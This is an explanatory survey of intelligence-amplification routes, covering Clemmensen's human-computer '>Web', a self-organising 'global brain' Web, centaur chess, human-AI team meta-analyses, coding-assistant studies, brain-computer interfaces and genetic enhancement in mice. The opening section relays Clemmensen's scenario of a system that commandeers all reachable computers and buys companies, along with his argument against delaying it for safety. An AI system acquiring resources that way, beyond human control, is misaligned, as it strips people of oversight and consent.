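Dan Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, described how a small team might start the Singularity. He expected it to begin with an entity only modestly more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and he defined intelligence for this purpose as "technical creativity". Such an entity could start a feedback loop like Good's by improving the technology it was made of.

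Clemmensen doubted the other routes. He did not see how genetic engineering could work quickly. He considered it unproven that the brain had untapped potential and lacked only a better connection, as proponents of neural implants assumed. AI research seemed to him, as an outsider, almost entirely academic, with major gaps to fill. Collaboration between people and computers needed no breakthrough in neuroscience or the study of cognition. People would set goals, recognize patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store information, calculate, search for correlations and present the results. Developers could build the system piece by piece because each piece had immediate practical uses.

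Clemmensen thought that ordinary hardware would probably be good enough for a person and a computer to communicate. Players of video games such as Doom already take in a fast-moving scene with little effort, so the computer would present a technical problem as a moving picture. Three dimensions of space and one of time would represent some of the problem's variables, and color, texture and familiar objects would represent the others. The user would reply with a joystick and a microphone, which Clemmensen believed could convey decisions as fast as anyone can make them. The hard part was writing software that could choose a sensible picture.

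Clemmensen called the combined entity the ">Web". It would rewrite its own software until it made the best use of every computer it could reach, probably all those on the internet, and this would take "a few hours at most". It would then buy control of companies and order new machine tools. He thought this stage would take a planner of human intelligence between a few days and three weeks, but might take the >Web only hours. After that it could build Drexler's atom-by-atom machinery, and its growth would be beyond human comprehension.

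This timetable is hard to reconcile with his division of labor. If people supply the goals and decisions, each round of rewriting has to wait for them. Someone who makes one considered decision a minute makes 180 in three hours, which is very few for redesigning the software of the whole internet. The computer could go faster by making the decisions itself, but then the >Web would be a standalone AI that people had helped start. Clemmensen's argument therefore supports an easy start better than it supports an explosion within hours.

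He did not think anyone should delay the process to make it safer. He argued that delay was probably futile if the final entity was going to be bad, and that if it was going to be good, everyone who died during the delay would have died needlessly. But he warned that the >Web might begin with the politics of its first human members and do "something weird" until it outgrew them.

### The Web as a brain

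Other writers expected the whole network to become the mind. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen complained that none of the proposals he had read explained clearly how a network would learn, think or discover anything. He and Johan Bollen, his colleague at the Free University of Brussels, tried to supply a mechanism.

Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, proposed that the Web could learn by Hebb's rule, which holds that the brain strengthens the connections between concepts that people often use together. Links would strengthen when many users followed them and weaken when few did. If a reader went from page A to page B to page C, the system would also propose new links from A to C and from B back to A. Users would see only the proposed links that had gathered enough strength. The system would need to store information only about pages at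 most two steps away, but repeated shortcuts could eventually connect pages that had started many steps apart.

In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) report testing the rule on small networks of English nouns that began with random links. Several thousand people browsed the networks, and their choices produced links between words with related meanings. This is good evidence that a network can learn from its users without an editor. But the users already knew how the nouns were related, so the network only recorded what they knew.

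Heylighen and Bollen counted a process called spreading activation as thinking. In their example, your dog keeps licking a mirror and you want to know why. A keyword search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" will miss an article about animals that like touching glass. Spreading activation gives each search word a starting value and passes it along the links in proportion to their strength, and a page's score is the sum of the values that reach it. Suppose "dog" passes 0.6 to "animal", "licking" passes 0.5 to "touching" and "mirror" passes 0.8 to "glass". A page linked at half strength to "animal", "touching" and "glass" scores half of 1.9, or 0.95, while a page linked at half strength only to "animal" scores 0.3. The article on touching glass therefore comes first, even if it contains none of the search words.

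Heylighen and Bollen described the network as thinking because it can combine concepts that nobody has linked before. They expected it to answer practically any question "for which an answer somewhere exists". That would be extremely useful, but finding what somebody has already written is more like having an excellent memory than a superhuman mind.

They reserved the word "metarationality" for a network that could create new concepts and rules. If most dogs recorded as licking mirrors also had a certain nervous disease, the network might infer that mirror-licking was a symptom, even if nobody had thought so before. They believed this would make its thinking qualitatively different from human thought, as in Vinge's strong superhumanity, but admitted that nobody had yet joined the available techniques into one system. If the network made such discoveries by itself, its users would supply the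 data and a machine would do the reasoning, which is closer to standalone AI than to amplification.

Heylighen and Bollen gave people a larger role elsewhere in the design. The network would look for gaps and contradictions in its knowledge and ask the person most likely to resolve them. A line of thought might pass from one person to the Web, to another person and back again, and implants might eventually remove the delay of typing. People might refuse to answer, so access could depend on contributing knowledge. Heylighen and Bollen were much less confident that people who shared knowledge would come to share goals. Without shared goals, the network might hold more knowledge than any of its users but would have no common purpose for using it.

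### Chess as a test

Chess is a good test of whether a combination beats its parts, because people, computers and teams can all play by the same rules. Vinge proposed human-computer chess teams in 1993, and Garry Kasparov played the first match of this kind in 1998. He had recently lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue, but he wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he would have liked his chances in a rematch that year if he had prepared better. The best human and the best machine were probably still close in strength.

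Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* reports that each man used a chess program to explore possible moves and could consult a large database of games. They drew the six-game match 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Six games are weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect if the computers caught the weaker player's mistakes and so reduced the stronger player's advantage.

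The 2005 PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament, an online chess event, allowed computer assistance. Two Hydra machines with special chess hardware failed to reach the quarter-finals, which ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called the "shocker of the event". When four entrants were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the most powerful player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, however, two amateurs using three computers, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament after beating teams of strong grandmasters, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported. Their American ratings were 1685 and just under 1400, whereas grandmasters are usually rated above 2500.

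Since the amateurs clearly did not win by knowing more about chess, they may have won by using their computers more skillfully, though better equipment or luck could also explain one victory. A player whose team did badly in the tie-breaks of a later event told ChessBase that a team needs "a strict division of tasks" to succeed.

Strong hardware soon did better. A team running Hydra won the next tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that in June 2007 a 32-processor computer playing on its own finished first in a qualifier with 112 participants. It came only sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the main chess openings, won, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). But Vasik had also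 written the powerful chess program Rybka, so the team may have won more because of better software than because of human judgment during the games.

Teams that included people were therefore still winning in mid-2007, but these tournaments do not show when human partners stopped improving the best engines' play. The date probably depended on the person, the hardware and the time allowed per move. Engines are now far stronger, and a person who overrules one is much more likely to reject a good move than to correct a bad one.

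### Human-AI teams in experiments

Experiments on other tasks also suggest that people help most when they are better than the machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

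The combinations beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain. But they fell short of whichever partner did better alone by 0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39. Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain over people alone "augmentation" and a gain over both partners "synergy". Clemmensen's route requires synergy, because if a team does worse than its computer does alone, the computer would get better results working without the people.

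The average combines very different results. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. The AI also scored 73 percent at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people scored only 55 percent, and the combination reached 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, so they could overrule the AI even when it was right.

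Most of these experiments asked people to choose among fixed options. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, looked more promising, with an average synergy of 0.19. But that average came from only 34 results and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better partner, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the 171 results for which experimenters had also tested the AI by itself. The shortfall remained even though the AI was much more capable. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so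 errors by the agents could have affected the estimates.

Combinations of people and AI did better in the 2026 analysis when the two handled different parts of the task, as Clemmensen had proposed. This is only a correlation across studies, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts to each partner in advance.

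These averages are evidence against the idea that adding a person to a strong AI generally improves it. They are weaker evidence against a superhuman team, which would be most valuable on problems that neither partner could solve alone. The 2024 analysis left out such problems because it required a score for each partner working separately. Most people in these experiments also had little chance to develop the long partnership that Licklider and Engelbart had in mind.

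### Coding assistants at work

Software companies have now tried longer partnerships on a large scale. Their experience bears directly on Clemmensen's proposal because he expected the Web to grow by rewriting software and thought better programming tools were the most cost-effective way to bring the Singularity closer.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues normally review before adding it to a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

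Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after the developer adopted AI with how coworkers' output changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, although the AI models were also improving. Two other statistical methods gave gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. But they regard their own figures as an upper bound for the industry, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools. They also cite an earlier trial in which AI made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower.

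Human review did not keep up, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden collapse in quality, though slower damage to the code might not have shown up yet. By the end of the study, the company labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI. Part of the gain came from giving people a smaller role, so the gain is an awkward example of human amplification.

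More code does not necessarily mean more useful software, either. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Those who used every kind of tool, including agents that work unattended, saved 180 percent more sets of changes, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. The researchers also found moderately more new apps on four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not rise. Either many of the new apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

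Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose one stage of production depends equally on machine output X and human effort H, and both start at 1. With this elasticity, the stage produces (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If X grows without limit while H stays at 1, production approaches the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, so unlimited code would yield only about 26 percent more finished work in this example. A similar ceiling follows from Licklider's log of his working hours.

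The ceiling would rise if machines also reviewed and released software. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of these bottlenecks. But removing each human stage makes the process less of a partnership, so the fastest version of Clemmensen's loop would probably have no people in it. Neither coding study measures how fast that loop can run, because neither examines whether developers used their extra output to build better AI. Both studies also count code and releases, so they cannot show whether working with AI helped anyone have an idea they could not have had without it.

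## Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the nervous system or writes signals to it. People who work with chess engines or coding assistants still exchange information with the machine only through their eyes, ears, voices and fingers. In the 1990s, some supporters of amplification hoped that a direct link would remove the delay this causes and eventually expand what a person could think. Interfaces have since helped some paralyzed people regain much of their ability to communicate, but there is no sign that one has made a healthy person more intelligent.

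### How an interface reads and writes

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Electrodes inside the brain can record single neurons, but implanting them requires surgery.

A computer then has to decode the recording. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns attempted speech into text. Its user has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which English speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely words in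 a vocabulary of more than 125,000, and the computer can read the sentence aloud in an imitation of his old voice.

The decoder learns from examples whose answers the engineers already know. Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, trained its decoder this way with Kenneth Shock, another man with ALS. According to Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026), engineers guided him through sentences and matched his brain signals to the words. He first spoke the words aloud, then mouthed them, and finally imagined saying them without moving.

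A device writes signals by passing small currents through its electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. This works best when engineers know what the neurons normally respond to. A cochlear implant, for example, stimulates the auditory nerve, whose fibers are arranged by pitch.

Adding to thought is much harder than reading out a movement. When a paralyzed man tries to say "water", his brain has already chosen the word and prepared the movements, so the decoder only has to recognize them. To give him a new idea, engineers would need to know which pattern of brain activity would mean that idea to him, and they could not collect examples because he has never had the idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related difficulty in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As the reading-group guide *SRG 4* summarizes it, each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format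 for sending them from one brain to another.

Skills are no easier to transfer. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, considers copying a pattern of activity from one pianist's brain to another's. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and past practice. Jiang thinks stimulation might still speed up learning, and leaves open whether an interface could write purely factual knowledge.

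### What people expected in the 1990s

In 1993, Vinge thought that a brain–computer link carrying even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. He thought a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would first have to learn the fine structure of the visual system and place "an enormous web of electrodes" with great precision.

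Even that link would have used only a path the brain already has. Vinge's proposed embryo experiments were meant to add new paths. He expected no amplification in the first years, but thought the experiments might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". His figure of 100 bits per second was therefore a medical target, and he gave no figure for the rate a link would need to make anyone superhuman.

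In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 engineers would have perfected high-bandwidth connections to the brain, and that implants to improve perception, memory and reasoning would be coming into use.

Billy Brown, a member of the Extropians list, saw interfaces as a practical way to reach uploading. He argued in July 1999 that uploading was much harder than most of its supporters realized, and that people who concentrated on interfaces would get their first gains in intelligence long before uploading was possible. They could then upload gradually, and by the time a complete upload was feasible, he expected many people to be running mostly in software, with the physical brain as "merely one of many specialized computational devices". His plan would bring early gains only if the first implants made a healthy person noticeably more intelligent.

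### What laboratories had done by 1999

The cochlear implant was the only one of these technologies in routine use. A microphone picks up sound, a processor splits it into frequency bands, and each band drives an electrode at the matching place in the inner ear. By the late 1990s, many deaf adults with an implant could follow speech without reading lips. This supports Vinge's belief that people can learn to use an imprecise connection, since a couple of dozen electrodes did the work of thousands of nerve fibers. But the signal entered through the auditory nerve, the normal route, and the brain was already equipped to understand speech.

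Reading signals out was much slower. In 1999 Niels Birbaumer and colleagues described a speller for two people whom ALS had left almost completely paralyzed. The patients learned to make a slow electrical signal on the scalp more positive or more negative, and used it to accept or reject half the alphabet shown by a computer. The computer kept dividing the remaining letters until only one was left. The patients wrote real messages, at best a few letters a minute. At about one bit per letter, three letters a minute would be 0.05 bits per second, or one two-thousandth of what Vinge had wanted for stroke patients.

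A year earlier, Philip Kennedy and Roy Bakay had implanted an electrode in the brain of a patient who was also paralyzed by ALS. The electrode was housed in a small glass cone that encouraged nerve fibers to grow into it, which held the electrode in place. The patient learned to turn the recorded signal on and off. This showed that a paralyzed person could still control neurons that normally drive movement, but on–off control was far from enough for conversation.

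In 1999 John Chapin, Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues trained six rats to press a lever that moved a robot arm and brought them water. They recorded from dozens of neurons while the rats pressed, and built a decoder that predicted the lever's movement from the recordings. Then they disconnected the lever and let the decoder drive the arm. Four of the six rats routinely got their water this way, and with further training they moved the lever less or stopped moving it. The experiment, which used a movement the rats already knew how to make, showed that a decoder could control a machine in real time and that an animal could learn to use it without making that movement.

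### From a cursor to conversation

People with paralysis began testing similar implants in 2004 through BrainGate, a research program involving several American universities and hospitals. At first they mostly used the implants to move a cursor. According to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, typing by cursor eventually reached about 39 correct characters, or eight words, a minute.

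In 2021 that speed more than doubled when a man with a spinal cord injury imagined writing letters with a pen and a decoder recognized each letter from his brain activity. He reached 90 characters a minute with 94 percent accuracy, or more than 99 percent after automatic correction. The method was faster, without recording more brain activity, because the patterns of activity for writing different letters are easier to tell apart than those for moving a cursor.

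Decoding speech was faster still. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023) describes a trial in which a participant with ALS reached 62 words a minute. The decoder got 9.1 percent of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8 percent wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The higher error rate would make many sentences hard to follow.

Errors then fell sharply. Card and colleagues' system built on one described in 2024 in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*. When the user repeated sentences from a screen in tests, the newer system got more than 99 percent of the words right. His everyday use is more impressive because he chose his own words. Over nearly two years he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, without researchers present, and produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. He kept a full-time job. His caregivers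 needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment, which he could then use for up to 19 hours.

He rated 53 percent of his sentences as exactly right and another 26 percent as mostly right, and he corrected 13 percent himself, which leaves about 8 percent that were wrong. With an earlier decoder, he got more than 99 percent of the test words right at 31 words a minute when he tried to speak aloud. Mouthing the words silently took less effort and raised his speed to 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5 percent. All these results come from one man, so they show what is possible, but not what a typical patient should expect.

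Companies have enrolled more participants but published less detail. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* lists the company's own figures: 21 participants in January 2026, typing speeds of up to 40 words a minute for people who imagined moving ten fingers, and no serious side effects from the device. The threads of the first patient's implant pulled back from his brain, and Neuralink changed its methods for later patients. By late October, no health authority had approved the device for general use.

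Neuralink also reported that several participants could select targets with a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, about as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that one had passed 10 in his first week. In a test of this kind, picking the correct square in a grid of 32 would be worth 5 bits (2^5 = 32). Card and colleagues measured 2.9 bits per second for their user, whose electrodes were in the speech area rather than the hand area. If Neuralink's figures are right, its implant lets a paralyzed person do this task nearly as well as a healthy one, but a healthy person would gain almost nothing from it.

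Neuralink has since turned to speech. In November 2026, Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* reported that a participant had telephoned his wife in a synthetic voice and given commands to Grok, an AI agent that carried them out on a computer. Another new feature detects when the user wants to speak, so he no longer has to press a button. The company had tested these features on only one person and had not published detailed figures for their speed or accuracy.

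A rival, Paradromics, has announced that the first person to receive its Connexus implant can also speak through a computer. She is a Michigan woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease. She answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by telephone. The company quoted two replies that the system decoded without error, but a few sentences chosen for an announcement are weak evidence of how well it works every day.

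Progress on sending signals in through the visual system has been slower. Zheng and Meister wrote in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that, after decades of work, everyone who had received an implant to stimulate the retina's nerve cells was still legally blind. A newer implant called PRIMA has since helped some people with macular degeneration read letters again. This is a considerable medical advance, but it only partly restores ordinary sight and falls far short of the precise, high-speed link that Vinge imagined.

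### Words per minute in bits per second

Zheng and Meister give a simple way to compare these results with Vinge's target. They count five characters in an English word and one bit of information in each character. A character carries so little because English is predictable: after "the cat sat on the ma", almost any reader can guess the next letter. For the man who used the BrainGate implant at home, the sum is:

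56 words per minute ÷ 60 × 5 characters × 1 bit = about 4.7 bits per second.

The same calculation gives these rates for other ways of producing English:

| Way of producing text | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, moving a cursor | 39 characters a minute | 0.65 |
| Implant, imagined handwriting | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant, attempted speech at home | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
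| Skilled typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Vinge's target for stroke patients | 1,200 words a minute | 100 |

*Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter of English, and using the higher value would raise the implant's calculated rate to 7 bits per second. The calculation treats every word as correct, so the true rate was somewhat lower.

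By this measure, the implant reached about a twentieth of Vinge's figure. But Vinge did not explain how he counted bits. Computers commonly store each character in 8 bits, however predictable it is. If he meant 100 of those bits per second, his target was about 150 words a minute, which is close to ordinary speech, and the implant reached more than a third of it. This interpretation seems more natural, since stroke patients would not need to communicate seven times faster than other people talk. Under either interpretation, the implant user communicated at about 35 percent of the speed of ordinary speech.

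Other researchers have estimated that speech carries 39 bits per second, based on 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) explains most of the difference between the estimates. It used a language model to take the preceding conversation into account and found that English conversation carries about 13 bits per second, because listeners can often guess what comes next. An interface would be slower than speech by either method.

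### Whether a faster link would help

Musk has said that people "have a bandwidth problem" because they communicate too slowly through their fingers. If so, a faster interface would let a person work much more closely with an AI. The main objection is that the slow part is the person's thinking.

Bostrom argued against interfaces in 2014. According to *SRG 4*, he thought they carried serious health risks, would struggle to compete with the senses people already have, and would probably leave other limits in the brain in place. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, about ten times what Vinge hoped to get through the optic nerve, and a large part of the brain is ready to interpret them. Bostrom argued that extra data would do little to speed up thinking unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it. That would mean replacing almost the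 whole brain, and anyone who could build the replacement would have a human-level AI that did not need to be implanted in a person.

This argument is strongest against sending more information into the brain. Some of Bostrom's readers replied that people send information out much more slowly than they take it in, so an interface that read thoughts directly could still help. Zheng and Meister offer evidence against this reply too. They estimated how many different actions a person could choose among in a given time, ignoring variations that made no difference, such as how hard a typist hit the keys. Across many tasks the rate was around 10 bits per second, whereas the senses take in about a billion.

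One of their examples, blindfolded speedcubing, separates thinking from movement. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, and then spent about 7 seconds turning it. If fingers were the main limit, he should have needed far less time to study the cube than to solve it. Memory might be the limit instead, but a champion who memorized a shuffled pack of cards and recalled it after five minutes took it in at about 18 bits per second, which is not very different from the cuber's rate.

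Zheng and Meister concluded that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes it used, and that he could just use a telephone. They use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling that one's inner life is much faster than one's speech. They suggest that because a person could think any of a thousand things in the next second, it feels as though all of them were happening at once.

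The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's own survey includes rates of 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. If people could express themselves at 50 bits per second, an ideal interface would be about four times as fast as ordinary speech. That would be very useful, but still far slower than a computer.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit leaves out most of what the brain does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarizes their reply as saying that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the nervous system's neurons. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes Sauerbrei calling the finding on conscious tasks "airtight". His objection therefore matters a great deal for building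 artificial arms, but it offers little hope of faster reasoning.

Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in the question, defends fast interfaces in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He points out that a camera must take a sharp picture to read a license plate, although the number contains very little information. Similarly, a device may need to record a great deal of brain activity to find a few bits of intention. He also argues that people want to see and move, and would not be satisfied with a machine that described the view and moved their limbs for them.

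Both points are good reasons to build better medical implants. But Angle accepts that sending more data to the senses is unlikely to make people think faster. He also adds a calculation that supports Zheng and Meister's argument. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, recording the body's posture ten times a second would take about 465 bits per second, so the body could express far more information than the mind seems to choose.

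Jiang sees more room for improvement. All the existing measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans that never reaches the muscles. An interface might also predict what the user wants and reduce the work of selecting it. But the brain also produces many words that a person is only reading, imagining or holding back, so the user still has to confirm which ones to send. Jiang expects this step to limit speed more and more as the hardware improves.

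Bits per second also don't measure how much a choice is worth. A scientist who tells a computer which of two experiments to run sends only one bit, but that choice may determine a year's research. Someone who communicates slowly can therefore direct a very powerful machine, as the Neuralink participant did on a small scale when he gave commands to Grok. But the machine did the work after the command, and anyone able to speak could have given the same command aloud.

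### Whether anyone has become more intelligent

No known trial of an implanted interface has raised a healthy person's intelligence. Researchers have hardly tried, because almost everyone with such an implant has a serious illness or injury. The review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* found 15 studies of implants inside the cortex, covering 29 cases, and none of the patients had useful movement in their arms and legs. The trials measured whether the patients could communicate or control a device, not whether they reasoned better than before.

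Such surgery would be hard to justify for a healthy volunteer today. The volunteer can already talk almost three times as fast as the BrainGate user and move a cursor about as well as Neuralink's best participants, without risking infection or bleeding in the brain. Bostrom cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. Relief from a severe tremor might justify such side effects, but they would defeat the purpose of an implant meant to improve thinking.

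Better medical devices might gradually make enhancement safer and cheaper. Anders Sandberg, who studies human enhancement, nevertheless told IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* that the "killer app" for these interfaces was still replacing lost functions. He also saw a practical problem with upgrades, since he could replace his cellphone at a store but would need brain surgery to replace an implant.

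## Drugs, genes and embryo selection

Biological enhancement changes the brain instead of connecting it to a machine. Drugs alter the brain's chemistry for a few hours, while genes influence how it grows. In 1993, Vinge listed biology as one of four ways to reach superhuman intelligence but said little about it, so others had to make the case for it.

### Smart drugs and designer children

The Romanian pharmacologist Corneliu Giurgea coined the word "nootropic" in 1972 for drugs such as piracetam, which he believed improved learning with few side effects. The physician Ward Dean and the writer John Morgenthaler popularized these drugs in *Smart Drugs & Nutrients* (1990). They told healthy readers that piracetam, Hydergine and the hormone vasopressin could improve memory and intelligence, and explained how to order them from abroad.

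Most of the evidence came from animals and from older patients whose minds were failing. A drug that helps a damaged brain may do nothing for a healthy one. Even the evidence from patients was weak. Leon Flicker and John Grimley Evans reviewed the piracetam trials in 2001 and concluded that they did not support using the drug for dementia.

Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton University, expected much larger changes from genes. In *Remaking Eden* (1997) he argued that parents would buy genetic advantages for their children as they already buy private schooling, and that a society that allows private schooling would struggle to forbid genetic enhancement. He imagined the United States in 2350, when a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry added genes and run the economy, while the "Naturals" work for them. Eventually the two groups can no longer have children together. The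 GenRich are the "sinister elite" that worried Vinge, except that they emerge over centuries. Silver's scenario was speculative, since in 1997 nobody knew of a gene that would make a healthy child more intelligent.

### The 1999 mice

Two years later Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and their colleagues at Princeton seemed to have found such a gene, at least in mice. They studied the NMDA receptor, a protein on nerve cells that helps the brain form memories. It responds when two connected cells are active at the same time, which is how the brain links a sound with a shock or a place with food. One of the receptor's components, NR2B, lets more current through than the version that largely replaces it as an animal grows up. The researchers suspected this change was one reason adults remember less well than the young. They gave mice extra copies of the NR2B gene, active mainly in the forebrain, which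 roughly doubled the amount of NR2B protein there. They called the mice "Doogie", after a teenage doctor in a television comedy.

Flinn (2016), in *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory*, describes the tests:

- The researchers showed each mouse two objects, then later replaced one of them. A mouse that remembers the old object spends more time sniffing the new one. Both groups did equally well at first. After three days ordinary mice had forgotten the old object, but Doogie mice still remembered it. By the end of a week they had forgotten it too.
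- The mice received a shock in a particular cage while a tone played. Doogie mice froze more when they returned to the cage or heard the tone, even ten days later. They also stopped being afraid sooner once the cage and the tone no longer came with shocks.
- The mice had to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. Doogie mice learned where it was sooner, but with more practice the ordinary mice caught up.

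The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Doogie mice remembered objects four to five times longer than ordinary mice. *Doogie Mice*, a message to the Extropians list that September, described each test and said that Doogie had "easily" beaten the other mice at losing its fear. The researchers concluded that genetic enhancement of intelligence and memory in mammals was feasible. Their evidence was much better for memory than for intelligence, since none of the tests required a mouse to work out anything complicated.

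The same laboratory soon found that a stimulating environment could produce most of the effect without genetic modification. *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2001) compared Doogie and ordinary mice after some of each had spent three hours a day for two weeks in a large box with toys, tunnels and a wheel, which the researchers changed every two days. According to Flinn, ordinary mice that had used the box did as well as Doogie mice on the fear tests, and as well as Doogie mice without the box at recognizing objects. NR2B levels in these ordinary mice had risen by 250 percent. Doogie mice that had used the box did better than all the others only at recognizing objects.

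Laboratory mice usually live in bare cages, so the extra gene may have partly compensated for a lack of stimulation. If so, it would help humans less, because children already grow up with toys, schools and other people.

The original result was also hard to repeat. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Manipulating the Expression of the NR2B Subunit*, Hoon (2011) found that male mice with the extra gene tended to learn the water maze faster than ordinary males, but that females with it tended to learn more slowly than ordinary females. She found no difference in recognizing objects, the test that had made the news. In a second group of mice she found no difference in the maze either, although she confirmed that the gene was present and active. She thought differences in the animals' living conditions might be responsible. Tsien and other colleagues reported better memory in rats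 with extra NR2B in 2009, but that was not an independent check on his earlier result.

In 2001 Feng Wei, Min Zhuo and their colleagues reported that mice with extra NR2B also reacted more strongly to lasting pain from inflamed tissue. Yudkowsky had already told people attempting enhancement to expect this kind of side effect.

### Algernon's Law

The main objection to easy enhancement came from Yudkowsky, who wanted enhancement to work. In November 1996, he announced in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) a web page about a rule he called Algernon's Law: "Any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named it after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last.

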